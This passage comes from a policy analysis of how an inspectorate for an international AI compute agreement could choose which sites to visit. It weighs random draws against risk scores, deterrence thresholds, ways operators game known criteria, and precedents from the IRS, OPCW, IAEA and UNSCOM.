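Suppose again that an operator hides 130 sites of 16 chips each, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. If visits never miss, inspectors would have to visit only 2.3 per cent of the 235,000 hosts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the sites. That is about 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,650 a year. They would have a 77 per cent chance of finding a site in the first year.

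If there is only one hidden site of 16 chips, however, the formula requires inspectors to visit 95 per cent of the hosts, or about 112,000 a year. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) illustrates the same weakness with audits of data. If auditors check each item with a probability of 10 per cent, they are more than 99 per cent likely to select at least one of fifty bad items, but only 10 per cent likely to select the bad item if there is just one.

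The table gives Parshall's results for other sizes, with the number of hidden sites in brackets. The host counts for the two larger sizes follow from his other figures.

| Chips at each hidden site | Possible hosts | Visits a year, 10^25 FLOP run | Visits a year, 10^26 FLOP run | Visits a year, 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 235,000 | 24,112 (13) | 2,649 (131) | 267 (1,313) |
| 128 | about 21,000 | 8,239 (2) | 1,627 (18) | 181 (174) |
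| 2,048 | about 700 | 329 (1) | 329 (1) | 77 (12) |

An operator that splits its chips among small sites can choose from many more hiding places, but it also has more sites to hide. Even a single large site is easy to find, because few other buildings use as much power.

Small runs are difficult to find through random visits. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, would need only about two sites with 16 chips each, running for two years. By the same formula, inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year to find one of those sites. OSHA makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year, so random visits alone could not enforce that limit.

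Parshall's main results also depend on generous assumptions, including that the grid screen catches every hidden site in the smaller buildings. When Parshall adds back the sites that a simple screen would miss, inspectors need 1.9 times as many visits for 16-chip sites and 2.2 times as many for 2,048-chip sites. The 2,650 visits a year become about 5,000.

Inspectors may also visit the right building and find nothing, because the operator has moved the chips or disguised them as ordinary servers. If half of such visits fail, the number of visits needed doubles again, to about 10,000. Failed visits add proportionally more when the chips are all at a single large site. Inspectors would then have to go through the whole list of 700 hosts more than four times in two years, which raises the number of visits from 329 to 1,525 a year. Even that may be too few, since chips hidden well enough to escape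 one visit will probably escape the next.

The table also assumes that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. Parshall estimates that inspectors who don't know this need 6,748 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, before allowing for either kind of error.

These figures are for the United States alone. Even 2,650 visits is eleven times the number the OPCW made to the world's chemical industry in its busiest recent years. A national regulator could manage that many, but an international inspectorate would have to keep most of its random visits for declared sites.

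### Sixty visits for 400 declared sites

Suppose an inspectorate can make 60 visits a year to 400 declared sites, and its risk score puts 80 of them in a high-risk group. One site is in violation, and a visit to that site always reveals the violation.

| Plan | Chance of catching a violator in the high-risk group | Chance of catching one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 60 visits at random among all 400 sites | 15% | 15% |
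| 60 visits in the high-risk group | 75% | 0% |
| 45 visits in the high-risk group, 15 elsewhere | 56% | 4.7% |

The 75 per cent figure applies if inspectors draw 60 of the 80 high-risk sites at random. If they instead chose the 60 with the highest scores, those sites would certainly be visited, and the other 20 would have the same chance of a visit as the low-risk sites.

The best plan depends on how likely the violator is to be in the high-risk group.

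| Chance that the violator is in the high-risk group | Random draw | High-risk group only | 45/15 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% | 30% |
| 80% | 15% | 60% | 46% |

The three plans do equally well when the high-risk group contains 20 per cent of violators, because it also contains 20 per cent of the sites and the score is therefore no better than chance. Inspectors catch the most violators by spending every visit in the high-risk group if the score is better than chance, and by ignoring the score if it is worse, so splitting the visits never does better than both of the other plans.

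The argument for splitting visits is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. A new inspectorate would base its risk score mostly on judgement, and a violator who understood the score could try to move into the low-risk group. By splitting visits, inspectors give up some of the gain from a good score to avoid missing every violator outside the high-risk group. The OPCW makes a similar trade-off when it reserves 15 per cent of first visits for plants outside its top pool.

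If inspectors drew 15 of the 320 sites at random, with a new draw every year, a violator at one of them would still have a 79 per cent chance of escaping a visit for five years.

### How likely a visit has to be

An inspectorate doesn't have to catch every violator if it can make cheating a bad bet. An operator who cheats and escapes makes some gain, and one who gets caught pays a penalty. If P is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average only when (1 − P) × gain is greater than P × penalty. To remove the advantage, inspectors need:

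P ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Parshall takes this condition from a textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. If the gain is a quarter of the penalty, a 20 per cent chance of getting caught is enough. If the gain equals the penalty, the chance has to be 50 per cent.

Suppose the high-risk group in the 400-site programme is the 80 largest sites. The penalty for a violation is 4 at any site. A violation is worth 1 to the operator of a large site but only 0.25 to the operator of a smaller one, which has fewer chips. To deter violations, inspectors need a 20 per cent chance of visiting each large site, which takes 16 visits. At each of the other 320 sites they need a 5.9 per cent chance (0.25 ÷ 4.25), which takes 19.

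| Plan | Chance of a visit at the 80 large sites (20% needed) | Chance of a visit at the other 320 (5.9% needed) | Operators not deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 visits at random | 15% | 15% | Large sites |
| 60 visits to large sites | 75% | 0% | Smaller sites |
| 45 to large sites, 15 elsewhere | 56% | 4.7% | Smaller sites |
| 16 to large sites, 19 elsewhere | 20% | 5.9% | None |
| 80 visits at random | 20% | 20% | None |

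With visits weighted by capacity, 35 are enough to deter everyone. A uniform draw needs 80, because it has to give every small site the high chance of a visit that only large sites require. None of the three 60-visit plans deters everyone. The 45/15 split makes far more visits to large sites than it needs to and four too few elsewhere. An inspectorate with 60 visits could allocate 35 by capacity and use the other 25 for sites with chip gaps or other suspicious records.

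The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each operator knows its chance of a visit and cares only about the average outcome.
- Each operator decides about one site, once a year.
- A visit always reveals a violation, and violators who get caught keep none of the gain.
- The inspectorate knows what a violation is worth to each operator.

The third assumption is especially doubtful for AI. A large site can finish a forbidden run in days, so inspectors who visit months later can detect it only if the chips or the operator's records still show what happened. If inspectors missed the violation on half of their visits to violators, the programme would need 70 visits instead of 35.

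The size of the penalty matters even more. If it were 1 instead of 4, the weighted programme would need 104 visits, and if it were 9, only 17. The penalty for breaking an AI agreement is hard to predict, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation, leaving the response to later work. The gain from breaking one is just as uncertain. If a government thought that a secret lead in AI was worth 100 on this scale, inspectors would need a 96 per cent chance of catching it and would have to visit nearly every site it could use.

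Under the same condition, Parshall's target of a 95 per cent chance of getting caught would deter an operator whose gain was up to 19 times the penalty. If the gain were a quarter of the penalty, a 20 per cent chance would be enough, and inspectors could achieve that against 130 hidden sites with about 200 random visits a year instead of 2,650. Parshall calls the choice of target largely a political decision, and that choice changes the number of visits more than the screening errors do.

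### Extra inspections in Gujarat

A field experiment in India compared random visits with a regulator's own choices. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of pollution inspections at one group of industrial plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The regulator, identified in the replication data as the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, continued to choose its other visits itself.

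The extra visits found many violations but did little to improve compliance. Duflo and colleagues reported in a 2014 version of the paper that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants as those in the comparison group, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But the inspectors were no more likely to identify extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the standard. In the final version, Duflo and colleagues found that the plants had become only slightly more compliant.

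Their explanation is that the board had already been targeting the worst plants. They estimate that the board chose to visit half of all plants less than once a year, while it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In a simulation, the visits the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the board had what Duflo and colleagues call poor information about plants' pollution.

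This is good evidence that even a weak signal can make visits much more productive. But the threefold gain comes from a model that Duflo and colleagues fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of two sets of plants. Violations were also far more common than an AI inspectorate could expect, so the board had many chances to learn which plants were dirty.

The penalties may explain part of the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in the earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that regulation imposed most of its costs on extremely polluting plants. The average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group. For most plants, then, the experiment raised the chance of getting caught, but not by enough to make up for the small penalty. An AI inspectorate that made many random visits and punished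 only the worst violations could expect a similarly weak response.

### What random tax audits measure

The IRS also learns how common violations are from the random audits it uses to train its risk score. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS uses these audits to estimate how much tax individuals fail to report. They contribute to a wider estimate that Americans paid about 85 per cent of their tax on time and without enforcement in 2014 to 2016.

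A random sample can give some groups a higher chance of selection than others. In the programme's first round, the IRS selected about 46,000 returns, including extra ones from people with high incomes, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. This gave it enough cases to draw conclusions about a small but important group. An AI inspectorate could do the same with large sites, as long as it corrected its results for their higher chance of selection.

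Random audits underestimate violations when auditors miss some of them. GAO reports that the IRS's random audits implied $145 billion a year of under-reported individual income tax. The IRS raised the estimate to $278 billion after using a statistical technique to account for what its examiners had missed. If AI inspectors missed violations at a similar rate, their random visits would find only about half of them. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why its examiners missed so much.

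A small inspectorate would also have to wait for useful results. Suppose it made 19 random visits a year to the 320 smaller sites in the example and found no violations. After one year, it could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 15 per cent of those sites were violating the rules. After five years with no violations found, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent, which could still mean ten violators. If inspectors missed the violation on half of their visits to violators, both limits would roughly double.

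GAO also found that the IRS made too little use of what it had learned. Self-employed business owners account for one of the largest shares of unpaid tax, but the IRS's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding did not address them. An AI inspectorate could reduce the risk of underusing its own findings by agreeing in advance how results from randomly chosen sites would change the next year's programme. For example, if inspectors found more false declarations at low-scoring sites than the score predicted, the inspectorate would move a fixed number of visits to those sites.

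## How operators adapt to known criteria

A risk score works best when operators know nothing about it, but most would soon learn some of its criteria from published rules or by noticing which sites inspectors visit. They could then change the features of their sites that the score measures, and the inspectorate would catch fewer violators than it expected.

### Four responses

Some operators stay just under a threshold. Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in yearly revenue, with more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority. Firms above and below the line pay the same taxes. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examines firms' accounts from 1995 to 2007 and finds that a significant number reported revenue just below €6 million. It estimates that these firms reported 4.6 to 8.7 per cent less on average than they otherwise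 would have. Their spending on wages and materials suggests that they were under-reporting revenue rather than producing less.

AI agreements would create similar thresholds. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a computing speed above which a site is regulated. Scher and colleagues' draft sets it at the equivalent of 16 H100s, and the other two at roughly 100 and 1,000. Inspectors could look for an unusual number of declarations just below the limit, though many of these would be innocent if the limit were 16, because two ordinary servers together hold exactly 16 chips.

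An operator can also split its chips among smaller sites so that each looks unimportant. No AI agreement exists yet, so the best figures come from Parshall's model rather than a real case. In that model, if an operator doing a run of 10^26 FLOP replaces one hidden site of 2,048 chips with 131 sites of 16 chips each, inspectors need about eight times as many random visits.

Splitting also has drawbacks for the operator. Every site must hold a full copy of the model, and the draft's memory limit for unmonitored sites allows only a fairly small one, which needs more training to reach the same performance. By Parshall's estimate, an operator that kept to this limit would need 298 sites, and inspectors would need only 3.6 times as many visits as for the single large site. Each site would also need a visit from a technician about once a year, and electricians or internet providers might notice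 the unusual equipment. An inspectorate can make splitting less useful by scoring all of a company's sites together, much as the new US export rule counts data centres that work together as one.

Operators with several sites can move the forbidden activity to wherever inspectors rarely go. Chile bans sales of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. Fish vendors there rotate in groups between street markets on fixed days. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment, run with the government, that tested different inspection schedules. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, while researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake.

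Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points. Predictable visits cut it by 6 points, which could have been chance. Vendors were more likely to sell hake in the markets and on the days that inspectors had not visited. This last finding is weaker than the others because inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit. An AI company with enough free chips at another site could move a training run there faster than a vendor can move a fish stall.

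A more careful operator makes its records agree with each other. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study of Ecuador by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, which found that when the tax authority got better information about firms' revenue, the firms reported higher costs as well, so their tax bills stayed the same. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite a similar result from the United States, where small businesses reported higher expenses after the tax authority began receiving records of their card sales.

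If violators learn to balance their chip accounts, a balanced account becomes weaker evidence that a site is compliant. In the earlier example, finding no gap multiplied the odds of a violation by 0.63. If 90 per cent of violators avoided a gap, instead of 60 per cent, the multiplier would be 0.95, and finding no gap would hardly change the odds.

Honest operators also adapt to known criteria. According to Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, the US regulator of company auditors mainly inspects audits of riskier clients, and most audit partners try to predict which audits it will choose. Bhaskar ran a laboratory experiment in which participants audited a riskier and a safer client over 20 rounds. Inspections made participants work harder on the riskier client only, and those who faced inspections made more poor decisions about the safer client than those who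 did not.

A further experiment suggested that this happens mainly when auditors are short of resources. An AI company with too few staff might likewise keep perfect records at its largest campus and neglect those at its small sites. Inspectors would then find more errors at low-scoring sites, and some of those errors would look like cheating.

### When the violator can choose its site

The example with 400 declared sites and 60 visits assumed that violators stay in whichever group the score puts them in. But a violator that knows which sites are in the high-risk group, and can cheat equally well at any site, would choose one outside that group. Its chance of being visited there is zero if inspectors visit only the high-risk group, 4.7 per cent under the 45/15 split, and 15 per cent under a uniform draw.

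No other way of allocating 60 visits gives more than a 15 per cent chance of visiting this violator. The average chance of a visit across the 400 sites is always 15 per cent, so a rule that raises the chance for some sites must lower it for others, and the violator will choose a site where it is lower. A uniform draw is therefore the safest rule if all sites matter equally and moving is free.

A violator that splits its activity across sites loses some of this advantage. Under the 45/15 split, a violator using 17 low-risk sites would have about a 56 per cent chance of a visit to at least one of them, the same as if it used a single high-risk site.

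Moving also costs money and time, since an operator may have to lease another building or interrupt its work. It gains by cheating at a new site only if:

(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty > cost of moving

Here P is the chance of getting caught at the new site. In the earlier deterrence example, the penalty was four times what a violation was worth at a large site, and 35 visits deterred everyone, assuming operators couldn't move their chips. If the operator of a large site could move its chips to a smaller one, its chance of getting caught there would be only 5.9 per cent, and cheating would be worthwhile unless the move cost at least 71 per cent of the gain. With 60 visits, 16 to large sites and 44 to the rest, a moving cost of 31 per cent of the gain would be enough to deter the move.

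The answer changes again if small sites can do less harm. Suppose the high-risk group is the 80 largest sites, and a violator ignores penalties and chooses the site with the highest expected harm, which is the harm a violation would do multiplied by the chance that it escapes detection. The table shows the division of visits that makes the highest expected harm as low as possible.

| Harm at a smaller site compared with a large one | Visits to the 80 large sites | Visits to the 320 smaller sites | Expected harm at the violator's best site (undetected violation at a large site = 100%) |
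|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 48 | 85% |
| Half | 42 | 18 | 47.5% |
| A quarter | 60 | 0 | 25% |

The best plan thus ranges from a uniform draw to visiting only large sites, depending on how much harm a smaller site can do. The 45/15 split is close to the best when a smaller site can do half the harm of a large one. A good reason to rank sites by capacity is that a violator that moves to a small site to avoid inspection has fewer chips to misuse. Ranking by suspicion lacks this safeguard, because an operator can tidy up a site's records without giving up any chips. But ranking by capacity requires recent chip counts, because a site the inspectorate treats as small may have grown.

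### Which indicators are hardest to fake

An indicator is hard to fake if the operator would need somebody else's help, or would have to change something physical.

| Indicator, from hardest to easiest to fake | What a false figure would require |
|---|---|
| Quantities that inspectors measure themselves, such as chips counted in the building or power on their own meter | A change in the site itself |
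| Records held by independent companies or agencies, such as suppliers' sales and customs papers | An accomplice outside the company |
| Records held by a party with a stake in the site, such as a related landlord or a state-owned utility | A willing partner |
| The operator's own logs and customer bills | A false record that fits the others |
| Descriptions, such as the site's purpose or a customer's line of business | A false sentence |

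Evidence from Spain suggests that outside records matter most when somebody checks them. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms in sectors such as wholesale and heavy manufacturing were more likely than shops and restaurants to stay under the €6 million line. Wholesalers and manufacturers sell mostly to other businesses, whose purchase records auditors can compare with the sellers' accounts, so these firms had more to fear from extra auditors.

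Cross-checks make a false declaration harder to sustain because it has to match several records. If an operator with 10,000 H100s declares 8,000, the suppliers' records will show 2,000 more than declared, and the electricity meter will show about 2.7 MW that the declared chips don't explain. The operator needs a false explanation for each discrepancy, and each explanation creates another record that inspectors can check.

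If four independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a lie, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will. But if all four use figures from the same company spreadsheet, the combined chance may still be only 30 per cent. Ecuador's experience suggests the same weakness. Firms there adjusted their reported costs, which the authority found harder to verify than revenue.

Electricity offers an especially good cross-check because the power entering a line equals the power leaving it, apart from small losses. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology and found they agreed to within about 0.02 per cent of the load. A false reading on one meter would therefore stand out, unless the same government controlled both meters and was protecting the site.

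### Whether to publish the criteria

The OPCW publishes its whole formula, while the US Internal Revenue Service keeps the formula for its main risk score secret. Publication lets governments check that the inspectorate followed its own rules, and secrecy can cause distrust. But publication also lets operators calculate what would lower their scores.

Operators can easily work out some ways to lower their score under the OPCW's published formula. Its factor for yearly output triples when production reaches 1,000 tonnes, so a plant just above that threshold could cut its score to a third by reporting slightly less. The OPCW also warns that late declarations can leave sites out of the selection, and that inaccurate ones can send inspectors to irrelevant plants. Even so, publishing the formula does the OPCW limited harm, because every plant stays in a random draw and chemical plants change slowly.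 AI sites can change much faster, so publishing selection criteria would harm an AI inspectorate more.

The 400-site example gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. If a violator wants a low-risk site but guesses a site's group wrong one time in ten, its chance of being inspected under the 45/15 split is 9.8 per cent, about twice what it would be if the groups were public.

That advantage would probably shrink as operators compared their experiences. Even a random draw can become predictable. The World Bank's Development Impact blog describes audits of a public employment programme in the Indian state of Jharkhand from 2016 to 2019. Officials drew the order at random but did not repeat any audits, so local administrators could judge their chances of being next by who had not yet been audited. If an AI inspectorate drew 60 of 400 sites a year this way, the first 60 would face no further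 inspection for at least five years, and the last 40 would know that they would be inspected in the seventh year. Including every site in each year's draw avoids this.

Announcing where enforcement will happen can deter more violations than secrecy. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) explains this with police on a road. If there are too few officers to make speeding risky everywhere, drivers who don't know where the officers are will speed along the whole road. If the police announce their positions, drivers will at least slow down there. With more officers or higher fines, secrecy works better, because drivers have reason to obey the limit everywhere.

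The same reasoning applies to inspections if operators can't move. Suppose a 20 per cent chance of a visit is just enough to deter a violation at any of the 400 sites. A uniform draw of 60 visits gives each site a 15 per cent chance and deters nobody. If the inspectorate announced that it would draw from only 300 named sites, each of those would face a 20 per cent chance and their operators would comply, but the other 100 would be free to cheat. With 80 visits, the inspectorate could deter all 400 operators.

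The plan would fail if operators could move forbidden work to the 100 exempt sites, because the announcement would reveal which sites those are. Lazear's argument for announcements therefore applies best to operators with a single site, and least well to a government or large company with many.

Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, argues that auditors deter fraud better by varying their methods at random, because people who face the same method many times can learn its weaknesses. In the extreme case, an auditor can gain by refusing to audit at all, even when audits are free.

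The Chilean experiment offers some support. Weekly visits cut hake sales by 16 percentage points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, perhaps because vendors who saw inspectors more often learned faster how to avoid fines. But this difference could be due to chance.

Okat's argument is about audit methods, but an inspectorate could extend it to site selection by occasionally passing over its most suspicious site. Operators would then find it harder to work out which indicators trigger a visit. However, skipping that site would be a serious mistake if it was in violation, and most AI sites would get too few visits for their operators to learn much from them anyway. Varying what inspectors check during a visit would bring the same benefit with less risk.

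Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. They assume that a decision-maker announces a rule and that people then change their data whenever the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. They look for the rule that works best after everyone has adapted.

Suppose an inspectorate wants its high-risk group to include every site with at least 10,000 chips, and operators can under-report by up to 10 per cent without detection. A cut-off of 9,000 reported chips would still include all of these sites, although honest operators with 9,000 to 10,000 chips would get extra visits. A score that rises smoothly with size would also help, because leaving out a few chips would barely change it. The same reasoning favours indicators that are hard for operators to change, even if easier ones predicted violations better before anyone knew about them.

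### Changing weights, secret weights and a random floor

Changing the weights every year makes it risky for an operator to arrange its sites around last year's score. In the earlier comparison of three sites, multiplying suspicion by size ranked the 100,000-chip campus above the rented hall, but using the square root of size reversed the order. If the inspectorate picked one of these formulas at random each year, neither operator could be sure of ranking below the other. But changing formulas would make results harder to compare across years, and governments might suspect that a change was aimed at them. Choosing at random from a short list that states had approved in advance would reduce that suspicion.

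The inspectorate could also publish its criteria but keep the weights or cut-offs secret. Ferro (2026) describes a similar approach with Bogotá's speed cameras, where drivers know the speed limit but not the speed at which they will get a ticket. An operator can't report just under a cut-off it doesn't know, but it still knows which facts count and can try to improve all of them. Secrecy therefore protects better against small adjustments near a threshold than against an operator that makes everything it reports look innocent.

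A random floor works even if the operator knows every criterion and weight. In the 400-site example, a 10 per cent floor would take 40 visits, drawn at random from all the sites. The other 20 visits could go to the high-risk group, raising the chance of a visit there to 35 per cent. The table compares this plan with the others.

| Plan | Chance of catching a violator that doesn't adapt, if 80% of them are in the high-risk group | Chance of catching one that chooses the safest site |
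|---|---|---|
| High-risk group only | 60% | 0% |
| 45/15 split | 46% | 4.7% |
| 10 per cent floor | 30% | 10% |
| Uniform draw | 15% | 15% |

All four plans catch 15 per cent of violators if three-quarters of violators adapt. If fewer adapt, visiting only the high-risk group catches the most, and if more adapt, a uniform draw does. A careless company may never look at the criteria, but a government with a secret project almost certainly would, and its violation could do far more harm. The share that adapts would probably also grow as operators gained experience, so the floor may have to rise.

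## Charges of political bias and ways to answer them

A government whose sites get more visits than a rival's may call the selection biased, whether or not it has anything to hide. The inspectorate needs to know whether the complaint is true, because bias wastes visits. If the complaint is false, the inspectorate needs to be able to show that, because a government that distrusts inspectors may stop letting them in.

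The complaint can be about the criteria, the staff who apply them or the sources of the information, and each version needs different evidence.

| Complaint | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The criteria favour some states | Sites in one country get more visits than similar sites elsewhere, although random visits find no more violations there |
| The staff favour some states | Staff overrule the score more often for some countries, or treat nearly identical files differently |
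| The information comes from rivals | Most tips about a country come from its opponents, and those tips are wrong more often than others |

An uneven distribution of visits among countries does not by itself support any of these complaints, because a country with 60 per cent of the world's large AI sites should expect about 60 per cent of the visits to large sites.

### Fairness to countries or to plants

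Members of the OPCW argued for years about how much a country's number of plants should affect its chance of a visit. Sengupta and Hassan write in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the draw gave every country the same chance from 2002 to 2007, after using a different formula in the first two years.

They also compared the equal draw with the geographical part of the 2008 formula by the number of countries where inspectors could expect to find at least one violation. On data for 77 countries, the formula scored 3 to 8 per cent better. The calculation assumes that an inspection is equally likely to reveal a violation at any site in any country, a choice they made "for mathematical simplicity as well as political correctness". A state that thinks its rivals are more likely than others to cheat would reject that assumption. Inspection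 results could not settle the matter, because the OPCW found no violations in its 521 visits to ordinary plants from April 2000 to the end of 2007.

Sengupta and Hassan also describe three plans from 2004 to 2007 that would have let states influence the selection by giving "nomination points" to plants. One plan came from the United States and Switzerland, and the other two from diplomats leading the talks. Three days after the last plan, the Director-General announced a method without nominations. States may have been unable to agree on nominations because a state could have used them to steer inspectors towards a rival's plants without giving a reason.

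Member states agreed on some protection against neglect and favouritism. Under their guidelines, no country with industrial sites should go more than about eight years between inspections, according to Gülay and Forman. The Executive Council also asked for the yearly performance reports, as the OPCW noted when it introduced the current method.

### Russia's objections at the IAEA

The IAEA's dispute from 2012 to 2014 was about judgement rather than a formula. The agency had long planned inspections facility by facility, with a set frequency for each type. After discovering in 1991 that it had missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, it began to assess each country as a whole.

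That allowed the IAEA to make fewer visits where it had more confidence. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that might receive one inspection a year instead of four if the agency was satisfied that the country was not secretly extracting plutonium from used fuel. In 2010 the agency's inspection department planned to extend this approach to every state.

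Russia challenged the plan in 2012. This surprised Rockwood, then a senior IAEA lawyer, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, was not under the kind of agreement the dispute was mainly about. But other governments shared some of Russia's worries. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the IAEA had used several names for its reforms and had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a test of methods it would later use elsewhere.

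The IAEA replied in August 2014 with a closed list of six factors that could affect a country's inspections:

- its type of agreement and the agency's past conclusions about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national system for tracking nuclear material
- the inspection methods that would work there
- its cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of inspecting there

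The agency said that political considerations would play no part, that it would follow the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that a committee would review every new plan. It defined cooperation by facts such as whether a state files reports on time and gives inspectors visas.

This did not satisfy Russia. In October 2014 its ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, called the approach "prone to politicization", according to Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014). He argued that cooperation and experience were subjective because the agency's own staff assessed them, and that almost anything could count as a technical ability. He accepted that the agency could use information from other states but wanted it to disclose the source, because he feared that intelligence services could otherwise use inspectors to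 check their own reports.

Rockwood thought some critics were really attacking the agency's right to look for undeclared material, and that giving up this right would bring back the approach that had failed in Iraq. This is a strong defence of the agency's powers, but it doesn't address Russia's point about judgement. Even when a report is clearly late, the agency's staff still decide how many extra inspections that justifies. A government can recalculate an OPCW score from published weights, but it could not use six factors without weights to predict how many nuclear inspections it would face.

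### Iran's accusations since 2025

Iran accuses the IAEA of helping its enemies. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board passed a resolution accusing Iran of breaking its nuclear obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Iranian officials called the resolution one of the "excuses" for the Israeli attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran formally suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*. In July a new law required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection (Reuters, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025).

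An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament alleged that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) gives no evidence for this charge and notes that the IAEA did not immediately respond. Nine days later, Iran's foreign ministry called the agency one-sided and biased, according to Patrika's *परमाणु निरीक्षण पर फिर टकराव* (2026).

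Western governments blame Iran for the disruption to inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November. They said the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, although inspectors were ready to return and faced no technical obstacle. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran replied that blaming it for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. It had already told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear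 agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

None of this shows that the IAEA chose sites unfairly or leaked anything. But a country whose enemies have bombed its nuclear sites has reason to worry about who reads inspectors' files. Governments could have the same fear about AI sites. Satellites already show where the giant campuses are, so the most sensitive files would cover small sites and the layout of power and cooling equipment inside buildings.

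### Spying through inspectors in Iraq

The evidence of misuse is much stronger for UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons before UNMOVIC replaced it. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission for spying in two separate operations.

The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the security services. Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says US officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The officials argued that this was Iraq's fault, because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime. Newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

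Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in inspection teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military, apparently without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians hid antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The White House and State Department refused to comment directly on this report.

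UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, said it had "never conducted spying for anybody", in remarks that the Global Policy Forum republished. A White House spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change Iraq's regime. Confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with eavesdropping, according to *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999), but his spokesman said he had no evidence at all.

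The claim about hidden antennas is less certain than the one about radio interception, because it comes from US government employees and classified documents rather than an official admission. The reports also can't explain why Iraq shut inspectors out, since they appeared months after it had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. Still, they gave Iraq's complaints a factual basis.

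In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, as UNMOVIC later did. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule for equipment, because a power meter or camera from a rival government could collect much more than the inspectors asked for. The inspectorate could buy its own devices and let the host country take a few apart, although the host might then learn how to fool the devices.

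### How a score can track nationality

A selection method can pick some groups more often than others even if it ignores group membership. The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Across about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an average audit rate of 0.54 per cent.

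Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap. Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and their audit rate was higher even among people who had under-reported similar amounts of tax.

A major cause was that the IRS had set its software to look for overclaimed credits among these claimants rather than total unpaid tax. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules about which children a taxpayer can claim, and such errors increase the credit. The claimants who under-reported the most tax had often hidden so much business income that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the credit. They were disproportionately not Black, and the software gave them too little priority because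 the credit was only part of what they owed.

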